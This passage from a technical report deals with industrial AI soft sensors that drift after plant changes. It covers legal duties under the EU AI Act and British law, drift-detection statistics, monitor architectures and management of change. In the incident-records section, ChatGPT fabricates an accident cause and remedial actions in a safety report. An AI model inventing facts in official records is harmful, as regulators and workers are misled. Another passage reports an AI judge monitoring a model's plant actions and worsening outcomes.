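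Suppliers can reasonably be excused for not knowing about a particular change in a plant, because they can't predict everything a customer's engineers will do and aren't told when a technician moves a thermometer. But they are responsible if the instructions omit the ranges the tool was trained on and the equipment it assumes, because they had that information from the start. Petuum's sheet of data channels and permitted ranges for cement plants suggests that writing some of this down is practical.

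Usually only the organisation that runs the plant can know both that the equipment has changed and that a tool depends on it. It also decides how many laboratory samples to pay for and whether anyone maintains the model. Its managers can answer that no single person knows all of this. A technician knows about the new part, a data scientist knows which inputs the model uses, and a shift supervisor knows how people use the output. A small company may have nobody who understands the model. PERA's *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* describes how process engineers, process-safety engineers, cyber security specialists and AI specialists developed separate responsibilities and vocabularies, and argues that this separation becomes inadequate once AI influences operating decisions.

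When a tool goes wrong unnoticed after a plant change, the organisation running the plant usually bears most of the responsibility, because only its management can appoint someone to bring together the information about the tool and the plant. The supplier is more responsible if it never established or disclosed the tool's limits, and the operator is more responsible the more evidence of the problem they could see. If the plant built its own model, the organisation also bears the supplier's share.

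### The European Union's AI Act

The Act divides duties between a *provider*, which develops a system or has one developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses a system under its authority. A refinery that builds a soft sensor for its own use can be both. Most of the duties that matter here apply only to high-risk systems, and they have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to two dates:

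- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms that critical infrastructure is in this group.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product. The same amendments moved machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these are also due to apply by 2 August 2028.

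The critical infrastructure entry covers only safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can apply to a power station, but generally not to an ordinary chemical works.

A *safety component* is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. The 2026 amendments exclude tools that serve only to optimise performance, assist users or control quality in ways unrelated to safety, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The same purity formula might therefore be a quality tool at one site and a safety component at another, depending on the harm an impure product could cause downstream. Article 3 does not define "failure" or "malfunction", so it is unclear whether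 either word covers a static model that still works as designed after the plant has changed.

Under Article 26, which the amendments did not change, deployers of high-risk systems must use them according to their instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor how the systems operate. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health or safety, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Where they control the input data, they must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

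The rule on input data helps with input shift but does little about concept drift. In the fouled heat exchanger, every input could be accurate and typical while the estimate was 15 °C too high. A deployer there would rely on the duty to monitor, and how well that works depends partly on whether the instructions explain what to check. If the instructions are poor, a deployer can follow them exactly and still misapply the tool.

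A deployer can also become a provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s intended purpose could define companies’ EU regulatory burden* explains that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. In the article's example, a company's staff start screening job applications with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, although Microsoft's terms forbid it. One lawyer calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies may become providers without realising it. An industrial equivalent might be a power company that buys a tool to improve a boiler's efficiency and later uses it to decide when the boiler must shut down. The company would then take on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

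Once the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system, the original supplier in such a case will have to cooperate with the new provider by supplying technical documentation, describing the known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This is close to what a plant needs to find out whether a tool suits its new task. But the supplier does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn the tool into a high-risk system. Suppliers have a reason to include that condition in every contract, and the plant would then have a provider's duties without the supplier's help.

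The Act covers changes to the plant around an unchanged tool in much less detail. A *substantial modification*, which can also make a deployer a provider, is a change to the AI system itself. Replacing the column's trays or moving a thermometer doesn't count, even if it harms the estimates more than a software update would. Such a change matters under the Act mainly if it takes the tool outside the conditions its provider specified or creates a risk that the deployer notices.

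Older tools may be exempt even from these duties. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A company running a private power station could therefore install a tool in 2026, rebuild much of the plant over the next decade and remain outside the high-risk rules throughout. Updating the tool to match the rebuilt plant might count as a significant design change and make the rules apply. This gives the company a reason, presumably unintended by the legislators, to leave an outdated model alone.

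### British health and safety law

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and HSE applies existing law. Most of that law sets goals and leaves the method to the employer, so it applies whatever technology a workplace uses. Where AI affects health and safety at work, HSE expects a risk assessment and controls that reduce the risks, including cyber attack, so far as is reasonably practicable. Its principle is that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it, which generally means the organisation running the plant. HSE also regulates the design and supply of workplace machinery, so suppliers are not exempt.

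The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 deal with a changed plant more directly than the AI Act does. They require employers to review a risk assessment when they have reason to suspect that it is no longer valid, or when the matters it covers have changed significantly. A new pump can trigger that review even if the AI tool is the same. Employers in the EU have a comparable general duty under a 1989 directive on safety at work.

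British law lacks a standard for judging the tool. Participants in the 2024 roundtable complained that no UK framework helped them decide how safe a given AI product was for controlling a plant, and HSE still describes its benchmarks as under development. The roundtable's most promising suggestion was to include the AI developer in a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if each quantity were too high, too low or absent. For the depropanizer, the team could ask what happens if the estimate is too low for a week, and the developer could explain which plant changes would cause this. IChemE notes that this takes a lot of the developer's time and might be hard to repeat at scale.

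### What incident records contain

There is very little evidence of how often such failures cause harm. Ringstad and colleagues mention reports of deaths associated with AI in manufacturing, healthcare and transport, but they don't count the deaths or analyse their causes. They also mention the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but consider the OECD's approach better suited to civil and ethical harms than to major accidents. The monitor draws on news coverage, so it misses failures that don't make the news, such as a purity estimate that is slightly wrong for a month. Even a report of a fatal robot accident may not mention whether the factory had rearranged the line beforehand.

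No published investigation appears to trace a major accident at a process plant to an AI model that had become inaccurate because the plant changed. This is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare. Most errors of this kind lead to poor product, wasted fuel or a badly timed repair, which companies have little reason to publish. The AI Act's definition of a *serious incident* also excludes near misses, because it covers only death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. After an accident, an investigator would need the model version, its inputs and its outputs to recognise the cause. Without them, the investigator could attribute the accident to a faulty instrument or an operator's error.

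People found the best-documented failures in this field by looking for them. Researchers found the jumps in Grampian's recall rate by running the tool on old screenings, and the sepsis figures came from counting alerts. Nobody seems to have looked for failures in the same way across industrial plants, and the HSE collection of AI use cases did not record failures.

AI can also make incident records less reliable. McDermid asked ChatGPT to write a RIDDOR report, the form British employers use to notify HSE of serious injuries and dangerous occurrences at work. ChatGPT invented a cause for the accident and remedial action that nobody had taken, neither of which was in his request. If an employer filed such a report unchecked, HSE would have a false explanation on record, and the real fault might still be in the plant.

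## How can the people running a plant tell that the model no longer fits?

Staff can test whether a tool still works by checking whether its inputs look normal, comparing its estimates with reference measurements, comparing them with a physical balance or an independent model, and looking at the model's reported uncertainty. Each check misses some changes, so the evidence staff have depends on which checks the plant runs. The input and uncertainty checks give results within seconds, but both miss concept drift.

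| Check | Input shift | Concept drift | Faulty input instrument | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input ranges, $T^2$ and $Q$ | Usually detects it | Misses it, unless the inputs change too | Often detects it | Seconds |
| Residuals against laboratory samples | Detects it if the estimates get worse | Detects it | Detects it if the estimates get worse | Days to months |
| Physical balance or independent model | Detects it if the estimates get worse | Detects large errors | Detects large errors | Minutes to hours |
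| The model's stated uncertainty | Sometimes detects it | Misses it | Sometimes detects it | Seconds |

### Checks on the inputs

A range check costs almost nothing and finds dead instruments and broken data links, but it can't find an unusual combination of ordinary readings. Principal component analysis (PCA) can. It finds the patterns in which readings usually rise and fall together, and two statistics then measure how far a new set of readings departs from those patterns:

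$$T^2 = t^\top \Lambda^{-1} t, \qquad t = P^\top x$$

$$Q = \lVert x - PP^\top x \rVert^2$$

- $x$ is the list of current readings, each expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below its average in the training data.
- $P$ contains the patterns that the engineers decided to keep, one in each column.
- $t$ is the strength of each pattern in the current readings.
- $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of the variance of each pattern's strength in the training data. Multiplying by its inverse divides each squared strength by its usual variance, so a big swing counts for less in a pattern that often swings widely.
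- $PP^\top x$ is a reconstruction of the readings from the kept patterns alone, and $Q$ is the squared distance between the real readings and that reconstruction.

$T^2$ therefore becomes large when the plant varies in a familiar way but by an unusual amount, and $Q$ becomes large when the readings no longer relate to each other as they usually do.

Suppose three thermometers close together in a distillation column have a correlation of 0.9 between each pair. The main pattern, in which all three rise and fall together, accounts for 93% of the variance. If the engineers keep only that pattern and the readings follow a normal distribution, 99% of ordinary readings give a $T^2$ below 6.6, and 99% give a $Q$ below 0.92.

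| Readings, in standard deviations from average | $T^2$ | $Q$ | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 4.3 | 0 | The column is hot, but no hotter than it sometimes was in training |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9.6 | 0 | The column is unusually hot, and the thermometers agree |
| 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 6 | The thermometers disagree, though each reading is ordinary |

The last row would pass a range check at three standard deviations, but its $Q$ is 30 times the normal average of 0.2.

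Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a monitor of this kind for a simulated plant that makes acetone. Its 42 inputs are 34 process measurements and eight controller outputs, which show when a controller is compensating for a fault. They fitted the monitor to 3,040 samples of normal operation, taken half a minute apart, and kept 23 patterns that explain 95.6% of the variance. The samples include deliberate disturbances and steady running at 70% and 85% of full throughput, but cover only about 25 hours. A monitor fitted to 25 hours of data from a real plant would probably raise alarms at the first change of season.

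Such alarms can correctly detect a change in the inputs even when the model still fits well. An alarm is therefore a reason to take a laboratory sample, but it isn't enough to show that the model is wrong.

The more dangerous mistake is to treat silence as evidence that the model still fits. Any input check is a rule that gives an alarm for some values of $x$ and not for others. With $a(x) = 1$ where it gives an alarm and 0 elsewhere, the alarm rate is

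$$\sum_x P(x)\,a(x)$$

which does not contain $Y$ at all. If only $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the alarm rate stays exactly where it was, however clever the rule. Input checks detect concept drift only if it also affects the inputs, as it did at the fouled heat exchanger once a controller raised the steam pressure.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) confirmed this by experiment in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted a known change at a random point in each. They ranked 14 detection methods by F1 score, which here combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of changes found. ABCD(X), a method that monitors only the inputs, ranked first on every dataset when the team abruptly rearranged the order of the inputs, but its average rank was 13.1 when they changed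 the correct answers for one class of cases and left the inputs alone.

The input check did almost as badly, with an average rank of 12.7, when the team removed every case in which one input was above its median. An input check can therefore miss even a large change in the inputs themselves.

### Residuals and the CUSUM chart

A reference measurement supplies the missing $Y$. Comparing it with the estimate detects both concept drift and input shift, provided the estimates have got worse. The comparison has to use the estimate from the time of sampling, not the time the laboratory reported the result, or ordinary changes in the process will look like model error. It should also use the estimate before any bias updating.

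A single residual says little, since laboratory and model errors both vary from day to day. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the evidence up. Let $z_n$ be the $n$th residual divided by the standard deviation that residuals had when the model was known to be good. The chart keeps two running totals, both starting at zero:

$$C^+_n = \max(0,\; C^+_{n-1} + z_n - k)$$

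$$C^-_n = \max(0,\; C^-_{n-1} - z_n - k)$$

The total $C^+$ grows when the estimates are too low, and the total $C^-$ grows when they are too high. The chart subtracts a small allowance $k$ every time so that random errors don't accumulate, and a total that would fall below zero restarts from zero. The chart gives an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold $h$. The usual settings are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

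Suppose the depropanizer gets a laboratory result every day, and a heavier feed arrives after day 3. From then on, the true impurity averages one standard deviation above the estimate.

| Day | Residual $z_n$ | Calculation of $C^+$ | $C^+$ | $C^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3, so restart | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so restart | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
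| 4 | 1.3 | 0.2 + 1.3 − 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.7 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 2.1 + 0.6 − 0.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.4 | 2.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.3 + 1.7 − 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.5 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 3.1 + 2.2 − 0.5 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 4.8 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 13 | 1.4 | 4.8 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 5.7, alarm | 0 |

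The alarm comes on the tenth result after the change. No residual was above 2.2, so a rule that requires one result beyond three standard deviations would not yet have raised an alarm. The chart also roughly dates the change to the first sample after the total was last at zero. Here that is day 3, one day before the actual change.

JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, lists averages of 10.4 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation with these settings and 465 samples between false alarms. An approximate formula in the lecture slides of Bourazas (2026), *Statistical Process Control*, gives 10.3 and 469. The three-standard-deviation rule takes an average of 44 samples to detect the same shift and gives a false alarm every 370 samples, but it is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more.

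In days, the delay depends almost entirely on how often the plant takes samples:

| Laboratory samples | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per eight-hour shift | 13 days | 3.5 days | 1.3 days | 5 months |
| One a day | 38 days | 10 days | 4 days | 15 months |
| One a week | 38 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 9 years |

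The real depropanizer had only about one laboratory result every four days, so a shift of one standard deviation would go unnoticed for about six weeks, plus the time the laboratory needs for its analysis.

Lowering the threshold helps little. With $h = 4$, Bourazas's formula gives an average delay of 8.3 samples, which is two samples shorter, but false alarms come every 169 samples instead of every 469. Sampling more often works better, even if the plant can keep it up for only a few weeks after some other check has given a warning.

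The figures in the table are for a sudden shift. If a model's error instead grows by 0.05 standard deviations a day, the CUSUM chart takes about 24 daily samples to signal, ignoring noise, and the error has reached 1.2 standard deviations by then.

It also shows averages, and SigmaXL, another statistics-software company, points out that the real intervals vary widely. Roughly one chart in ten will give a false alarm within its first 50 samples. The averages also assume that each residual is independent of the one before. Bourazas describes a one-sided chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 samples. If half of each deviation carries over to the next sample, the interval drops to 38 samples. Residuals from a process that changes slowly often carry over, especially if samples are close together. The standard remedy is to model the carry-over and chart only what that model fails to predict.

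The timing of samples can hide drift too. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) deals with drift that affects only some operating conditions, so a detector has to find where the relation has changed as well as when. Suppose a column's formula has become wrong only at high feed rates, which occur 10% of the time. Random daily samples would hit those conditions about once in ten days. A sample taken at six every morning would never hit them if the feed rate is never high at that hour. A plant that can't take more samples can still time some of them for conditions it rarely checks.

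### A penicillin soft sensor with an automatic alarm

Metcalfe, Acosta-Pavas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a machine learning operations (MLOps) soft sensor for real-time predictions*, automated this kind of check for penicillin production. They used a public dataset of 100 simulated fermentation batches and trained a recurrent neural network to estimate the penicillin concentration. The last ten batches contain process deviations, and the team used these to test whether their system would notice. It calculated the coefficient of determination,

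$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true concentration, $\hat{y}$ the estimate and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. A perfect model scores 1. On the batches with deviations, the score fell below the team's threshold, and the system automatically raised an alert and started retraining.

The study is a proof of concept showing that the whole chain from estimate to alert can run without a person. It is weaker evidence about how soon staff at a real plant would notice that the model no longer fits, because a simulator provides the true concentration at every moment, while a factory has to wait for laboratory results. The test also used deviations that the team knew were there, so it provides little evidence about slow ageing.

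$R^2$ can mislead because it depends on how much the true values vary. Suppose a soft sensor's average squared error is 1. In a fermentation batch where the concentration climbs from zero to a high level, the true values might have a variance of 100, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.99. In a distillation column that a controller holds near its target, the variance might be 2, and the same error gives an $R^2$ of 0.5. Engineers who apply a threshold suited to a fermenter could therefore reject a good sensor on a column. $R^2$ can also fall on a single column, even if the sensor's error stays the same, when a new controller holds the product steadier.

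Three members of the penicillin team have since worked on *STAMM*, a software framework from INRAE, the French national institute for agricultural research. It extends the idea to soft sensors in general by continuously tracking their performance, detecting drift and prompting maintenance. Software like this makes a plant less likely to forget a check, but each check still needs as many reference measurements.

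### Which drift detector is best?

Most of the many alternatives to the CUSUM chart also monitor a model's errors. The comparison by Cerqueira and colleagues is the most useful recent one for a plant because it combines real data with changes whose dates are known. Two methods, SEED and STEPD, were the most consistent. Both compare a model's recent error rate with its earlier one. When the correct answers changed abruptly, SEED had an average rank of 1.1 and STEPD 2.4, while CUSUM ranked in the middle at 9.2. Most methods did worse when the change was gradual.

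Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 datasets. They also found gradual drift harder to detect, but they ranked the detectors differently. SEED was fast but prone to false alarms, and CUSUM was among the fastest. They rated the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, as competitive because it gave few false alarms, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues ranked it among the worst whatever its settings.

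This may be partly because a detector's results depend on the model it monitors. In one of Iovine and colleagues' tests, a detector called DDM had the best overall score of the three detectors when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, with about 238,000 cases between false alarms. When DDM monitored a decision tree on the same data, it had the worst score, with a false alarm every 1,400 cases. The people running a plant therefore can't safely pick a detector from a published ranking. They would do better to replay the plant's old records with a known error inserted and see which detector finds it.

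Both studies assume that the correct answer arrives immediately after every prediction, unlike for a soft sensor with a daily laboratory sample. In the test just mentioned, the quickest combination of detector and model needed an average of 358 cases to find a gradual change, which is nearly a year at one case a day, and it missed 80% of the changes. A soft sensor should need fewer cases, because a numerical residual carries more information than a right-or-wrong answer.

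Both studies also used classifiers that kept learning from new cases, so the errors could shrink while the detector was still collecting evidence. A static model's errors persist until somebody intervenes, which suits the CUSUM chart. Bourazas notes that, if the chart's assumptions hold, no other chart detects a steady shift of known size faster at the same rate of false alarms.

### Physical balances and independent models

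Material that enters a process in steady operation has to leave it or turn into something else. A check based on this needs no training data, and it stays valid when the feed changes or the equipment ages.

The acetone plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated provides the numbers for an example. Its reactor makes 70 kmol of acetone an hour. The column's top product is 73.2 kmol an hour at an acetone fraction of 0.942, and its bottom product is 26.8 kmol an hour at 0.040. The acetone leaving is

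$$73.2 \times 0.942 + 26.8 \times 0.040 = 70.0$$

so the balance closes. Now suppose the top product's true fraction falls to 0.90 while a soft sensor still estimates 0.942. The rest of the acetone leaves at the bottom, where an analyser would read about 0.154. The total then comes to 73.1 kmol an hour, although the reactor makes only 70. A flowmeter that reads 1% wrong could explain about 0.7 of the difference, but not 3.1.

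The same balance is nearly useless for checking a soft sensor on the bottom product. If the true fraction there were 0.050 and the estimate 0.040, the difference would be 0.27 kmol an hour, well within a 1% error on the top flow. Balances are good for checking large streams but not small remainders like the one the depropanizer's soft sensor estimates, so the plant has to rely on the laboratory to check that sensor.

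A second model can help operators tell when the first no longer fits, if the two are independent. Two models fitted to the same records from the same instruments will mostly agree even when both are wrong, because a change of feed affects both in the same way. A second model is more useful if it takes different inputs, such as steam consumption for the heat exchanger, or if it is based on physical laws.

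A detailed simulation, or digital twin, can also go out of date. Vyas and Mercangöz used one to check proposed actions, and deliberately gave it the same equations as the simulated plant to keep the comparison clean. A real plant's twin starts to differ from the plant as soon as the plant ages, so somebody has to check the twin against measurements too.

### The model's own uncertainty

Many models output a confidence figure with their estimates. Adelard lists several ways to produce this figure: training the model to output it, calculating it from the strength of the output signal, or testing how much the output changes for similar inputs. It warns that the result is at best an approximation and that nobody should read it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. The figure comes from the model or depends on its outputs, so it can have the same faults as the estimate.

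Linear regression shows how weak the warning can be even when the mathematics is sound. For a formula with one input and $n$ training samples, the standard error of a new prediction is approximately

$$s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{d^2}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the typical error in training and $d$ is the distance of the new input from the training average, in standard deviations. With 181 laboratory results, as at the depropanizer, an input six standard deviations from the average gives an uncertainty band less than 10% wider than an average input does. No plant data could support an estimate that far out. The band stays narrow because the calculation assumes that the straight line continues for ever.

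A Gaussian process usually does better, because its uncertainty band widens as the inputs move away from the training data. But all these uncertainty estimates are calculated from the inputs and the old records, so concept drift doesn't change them. An input check misses concept drift for the same reason.

### Is it the sensor, the process or the model?

Once a check has given an alarm, staff need to know what to repair. A failed sensor needs a technician, a change in the process may need an operator, and a decayed model, one whose fixed formula no longer matches the plant, needs an engineer and new data. Several checks together can usually separate them:

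| Evidence | Failed sensor | Process in new conditions | Decayed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related instruments | One disagrees with the others | They move together | They agree and look ordinary |
| $T^2$ and $Q$ | $Q$ is high, mostly because of one reading | $T^2$ is high, and sometimes $Q$ too | Often both normal |
| Physical balance of measured quantities | Stops closing if it uses that sensor | Closes once the process is steady | Closes |
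| Laboratory result minus estimate | Off if the model uses that sensor | Small if the model still fits | Stays on one side of zero |
| Test to confirm | Check against a reference instrument | Look at the operating log | Take samples under several conditions |

In the example of the thermometers that read 2, −1 and −1, the reconstruction is zero for all three, so they contribute 4, 1 and 1 to the $Q$ of 6. The first thermometer accounts for two thirds of $Q$, so it is the obvious one to test. With only two thermometers, each would contribute half, so a plant needs at least three related readings to identify the bad one from the data alone.

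Control loops make this harder, because they can hold a wrong reading exactly on target. In one of the acetone plant's faults, a pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, so the controller lets the true pressure rise from 3.0 bar towards 4.2. Operators can find evidence of the fault in the position of the vent valve and in any instrument outside the loop.

The laboratory can also be wrong, and the easiest way to check is to repeat the analysis on the same sample. If the residuals persist, staff can compare the approximate date from the CUSUM chart with the plant's records. If the residuals began the day after a technician replaced a transmitter, for example, the new transmitter may be the cause. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* describes software called ROAM that reads shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals to correct a soft sensor before new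 laboratory data arrive. The logs and records help only if people have written down what changed.

More than one cause can be present, of course, and a plant that stops looking after it finds the first will miss the second.

### When a plant tests hundreds of channels

A single test at three standard deviations has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm. If a plant applies it to 300 independent channels, the chance of at least one false alarm each time is

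$$1 - 0.9973^{300} = 0.56$$

CUSUM charts on all 300 channels would give a false alarm every one or two rounds of tests, even when nothing is wrong with the plant. At one round a minute, staff would get more than 1,100 false alarms a day and would soon stop acting on them.

Engineers can bring the false-alarm rate for all 300 channels back to that of a single test by widening each limit from 3 to about 4.4 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of three standard deviations on one channel would then take an average of 13 samples instead of two. Replacing the 300 tests with one $T^2$ test and one $Q$ test avoids much of this delay, but normal variation in the other 299 channels can then hide a small fault on one.

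Another option is to wait for repeated evidence. *Slack More, Predict Better* suggests acting when a statistic exceeds its limit for several consecutive windows of data, or when performance falls by a set percentage from a recent baseline. Waiting works well against brief noise, but less well if deviations carry over from one window to the next. The recent baseline is riskier because a slow decline can lower the baseline too, as happened with the 30-day average at the heat exchanger. The plant should also keep a fixed baseline from when it accepted the model.

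Real channels aren't independent. One dip in steam pressure can set off a hundred alarms, so staff need the alarms grouped, with the earliest first.

### Adelard's monitor architecture

A check protects the plant only if something happens when it fails. In its report for Britain's nuclear regulator, Adelard describes an arrangement in which a simpler system monitors the AI tool and intervenes when necessary. It has three kinds of monitor:

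- An environment monitor checks that the inputs and operating conditions are within the range for which the tool is known to be safe.
- A health monitor checks the tool's internal state for signs of uncertainty or stress.
- A behaviour monitor checks that the outputs stay within fixed bounds.

Three regions determine when the monitors should act. The *safe region* comes from the hazard analysis and contains the conditions in which the system can't cause harm. The *effective region* comes from the supplier's specifications and tests and contains the conditions in which the tool is known to work. The *operational envelope* contains the conditions expected at the plant and should lie inside both. If conditions leave the envelope but stay within the other two regions, the tool may recover without help. The monitors should intervene when conditions leave either the safe region or the effective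 region.

Intervention means bringing the system to a safe state, handing control to something else, or both. Adelard expects that control will usually pass to a person, because if a conventional system could do the same job, the AI would be unnecessary. Handing control to a person works only if that person has time to act, and the operators of a fast high-pressure reactor may not.

The simulated acetone plant gives one example of a safe state. When the reactor's true pressure reaches 4.0 bar, an interlock stops the heating and opens the vents, and nobody can reset it until the pressure is below 3.8 bar. The gap prevents the plant from switching back and forth around the limit. The interlock doesn't use the controller's pressure reading, so it would still act if the controller's sensor read 1.2 bar too low.

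Adelard acknowledges that the boundary of the effective region is rarely clear, since a trained model can fail at isolated points well inside it. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs learns from the same training data as the tool, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on it. When a plant changes, inputs, internal state and outputs can all look normal while concept drift makes the estimate wrong, and Adelard notes that a wrong but plausible output is hard to recognise. It adds that some monitors may need to cover the behaviour of the whole system. For a soft sensor, that should include the slow comparison with laboratory samples.

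According to Adelard, some AI tools may be so complex that only another AI can monitor them. But in a simulation by Vyas and Mercangöz, the smallest model did worse with an AI judge than with no check at all. Language models proposed actions in 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which end in a plant stop if nobody acts. With the smallest model, 13 scenarios ended in a stop when nothing checked its proposals, 7 when fixed rules checked them, and 15 when a language model judged them. The three larger models did better, with 5 to 8 stops when their proposals were checked. These are small numbers from one simulation, but a plant should test whether an AI judge makes matters worse.

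Whether the tool is worth having depends on how tight the limits are. Adelard points out that a plant could restrict a tool to inputs it has already been tested on, but would then lose much of the benefit, because a main attraction of AI is its ability to handle new inputs. Limits on the outputs involve the same trade-off.

The cost of false alarms is easy to underestimate. Suppose the soft sensor saves a plant €2,000 a day, and a monitor checks one of its normally distributed inputs every hour. Whenever the input is outside its limits, the plant switches to its fallback for eight hours. Assume that nothing is wrong with the model or the process, and that successive readings are independent.

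| Limit, in standard deviations | Average running time before a false trip | Share of time on the fallback | Savings lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 370 hours | 2% | €15,000 |
| 2 | 22 hours | 27% | €195,000 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 hours | 52% | €377,000 |

With the limit at 1.5 standard deviations, the plant loses more than half the benefit, and its operators take over from the tool unnecessarily about once every 15 hours. Each handover carries some risk, so a very tight limit may not even be safer.

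A plant can sometimes avoid the trade-off by changing the surroundings instead of the limit. Adelard's example is a camera system that works only in good light. Software may be unable to detect reliably whether an image is bright enough, but the plant can install more lamps and a light meter.

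## What should happen to the tool when the plant or process changes?

Some plant changes are known in advance, often by weeks, because someone has to order a valve, book a shutdown or sign a contract for a new feedstock. That leaves time to find out which models the change will affect. Hazardous sites already carry out a formal review, called *management of change*, before they alter equipment, materials or procedures. Few people in the chemical industry had heard of management of change before an explosion in 1974.

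### The Flixborough explosion

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, produced a chemical used to make nylon. Six linked reactors held cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, at 155 °C and 8.6 bar above atmospheric pressure. On 27 March 1974 the fifth reactor leaked, and staff found a crack 2 metres long. According to Turney, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the managers decided to remove that reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe. The site's mechanical engineer had left for another job, and the staff who took on the work weren't qualified to design such a pipe. They drew it in chalk on the workshop floor, made it in about 30 hours and supported it on scaffolding. By 1 April the plant was running again.

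The pipe had a dog-leg bend, so the pressure inside it put a turning force on the assembly. Later calculations showed that the flexible bellows at its ends would probably fail at about 10.3 bar, below the 11 bar at which the relief valve opened. At normal pressure the bypass held for almost two months. It failed on 1 June, after a difficult start-up, and the escaping vapour exploded. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* reports that 28 workers were killed and 36 injured, with 53 more reported injuries off site, and that nobody had produced a drawing of the modification. Hansard (1975) records the court of inquiry's conclusion that the temporary pipe had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant.

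In the United States, management of change is a legal duty at sites that hold dangerous chemicals above set quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it under 29 CFR 1910.119(l), part of its *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The site must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before any such change, it must consider the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the duration of the change and who must authorise it. It must also inform and train affected staff and contractors before restarting, and update its documents.

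A site can follow all of this and still overlook its AI tools. The rule doesn't mention models or software, even in its list of the technical information that a site must keep current. It also exempts any "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that satisfies the design specification. Engineers write such specifications for the process, so a new part can satisfy them and still change a model's input data.

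### A model register

A site can close this gap with a register that lists everything in the plant on which each model depends. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, another article in the same anniversary series, describes computerised change databases that hold a job at each stage until somebody with the right competence has signed. If the register is connected to such a database, a work order can trigger a model review without anyone having to remember that the model exists. An entry might look like this:

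| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Steam-use estimate for the heat exchanger, version 3 |
| Owner | A named engineer and a deputy |
| Data channels, with units | Opening of steam valve TV-204, in % |
| Equipment | The exchanger, the valve and the controller that moves it |
| Procedures | Cleaning schedule, method of measuring condensate |
| Users of the output | Energy report, leak-detection model |
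| Last test | Date, result and the equipment fitted at the time |
| Fallback | Measure the condensate by hand once a shift |

Suppose TV-204 wears out. It is a linear valve, so a 60% opening lets through 60% of the full steam flow, and the model simply treats the opening as the flow. The stores department supplies a valve with the same size, pressure rating and fully open flow. It meets the specification, but it is an *equal-percentage* valve, in which each extra step of opening multiplies the flow by the same factor. At an opening $x$ between 0 and 1, a typical valve of this kind passes a share of the full flow equal to

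$$f = 50^{\,x-1}$$

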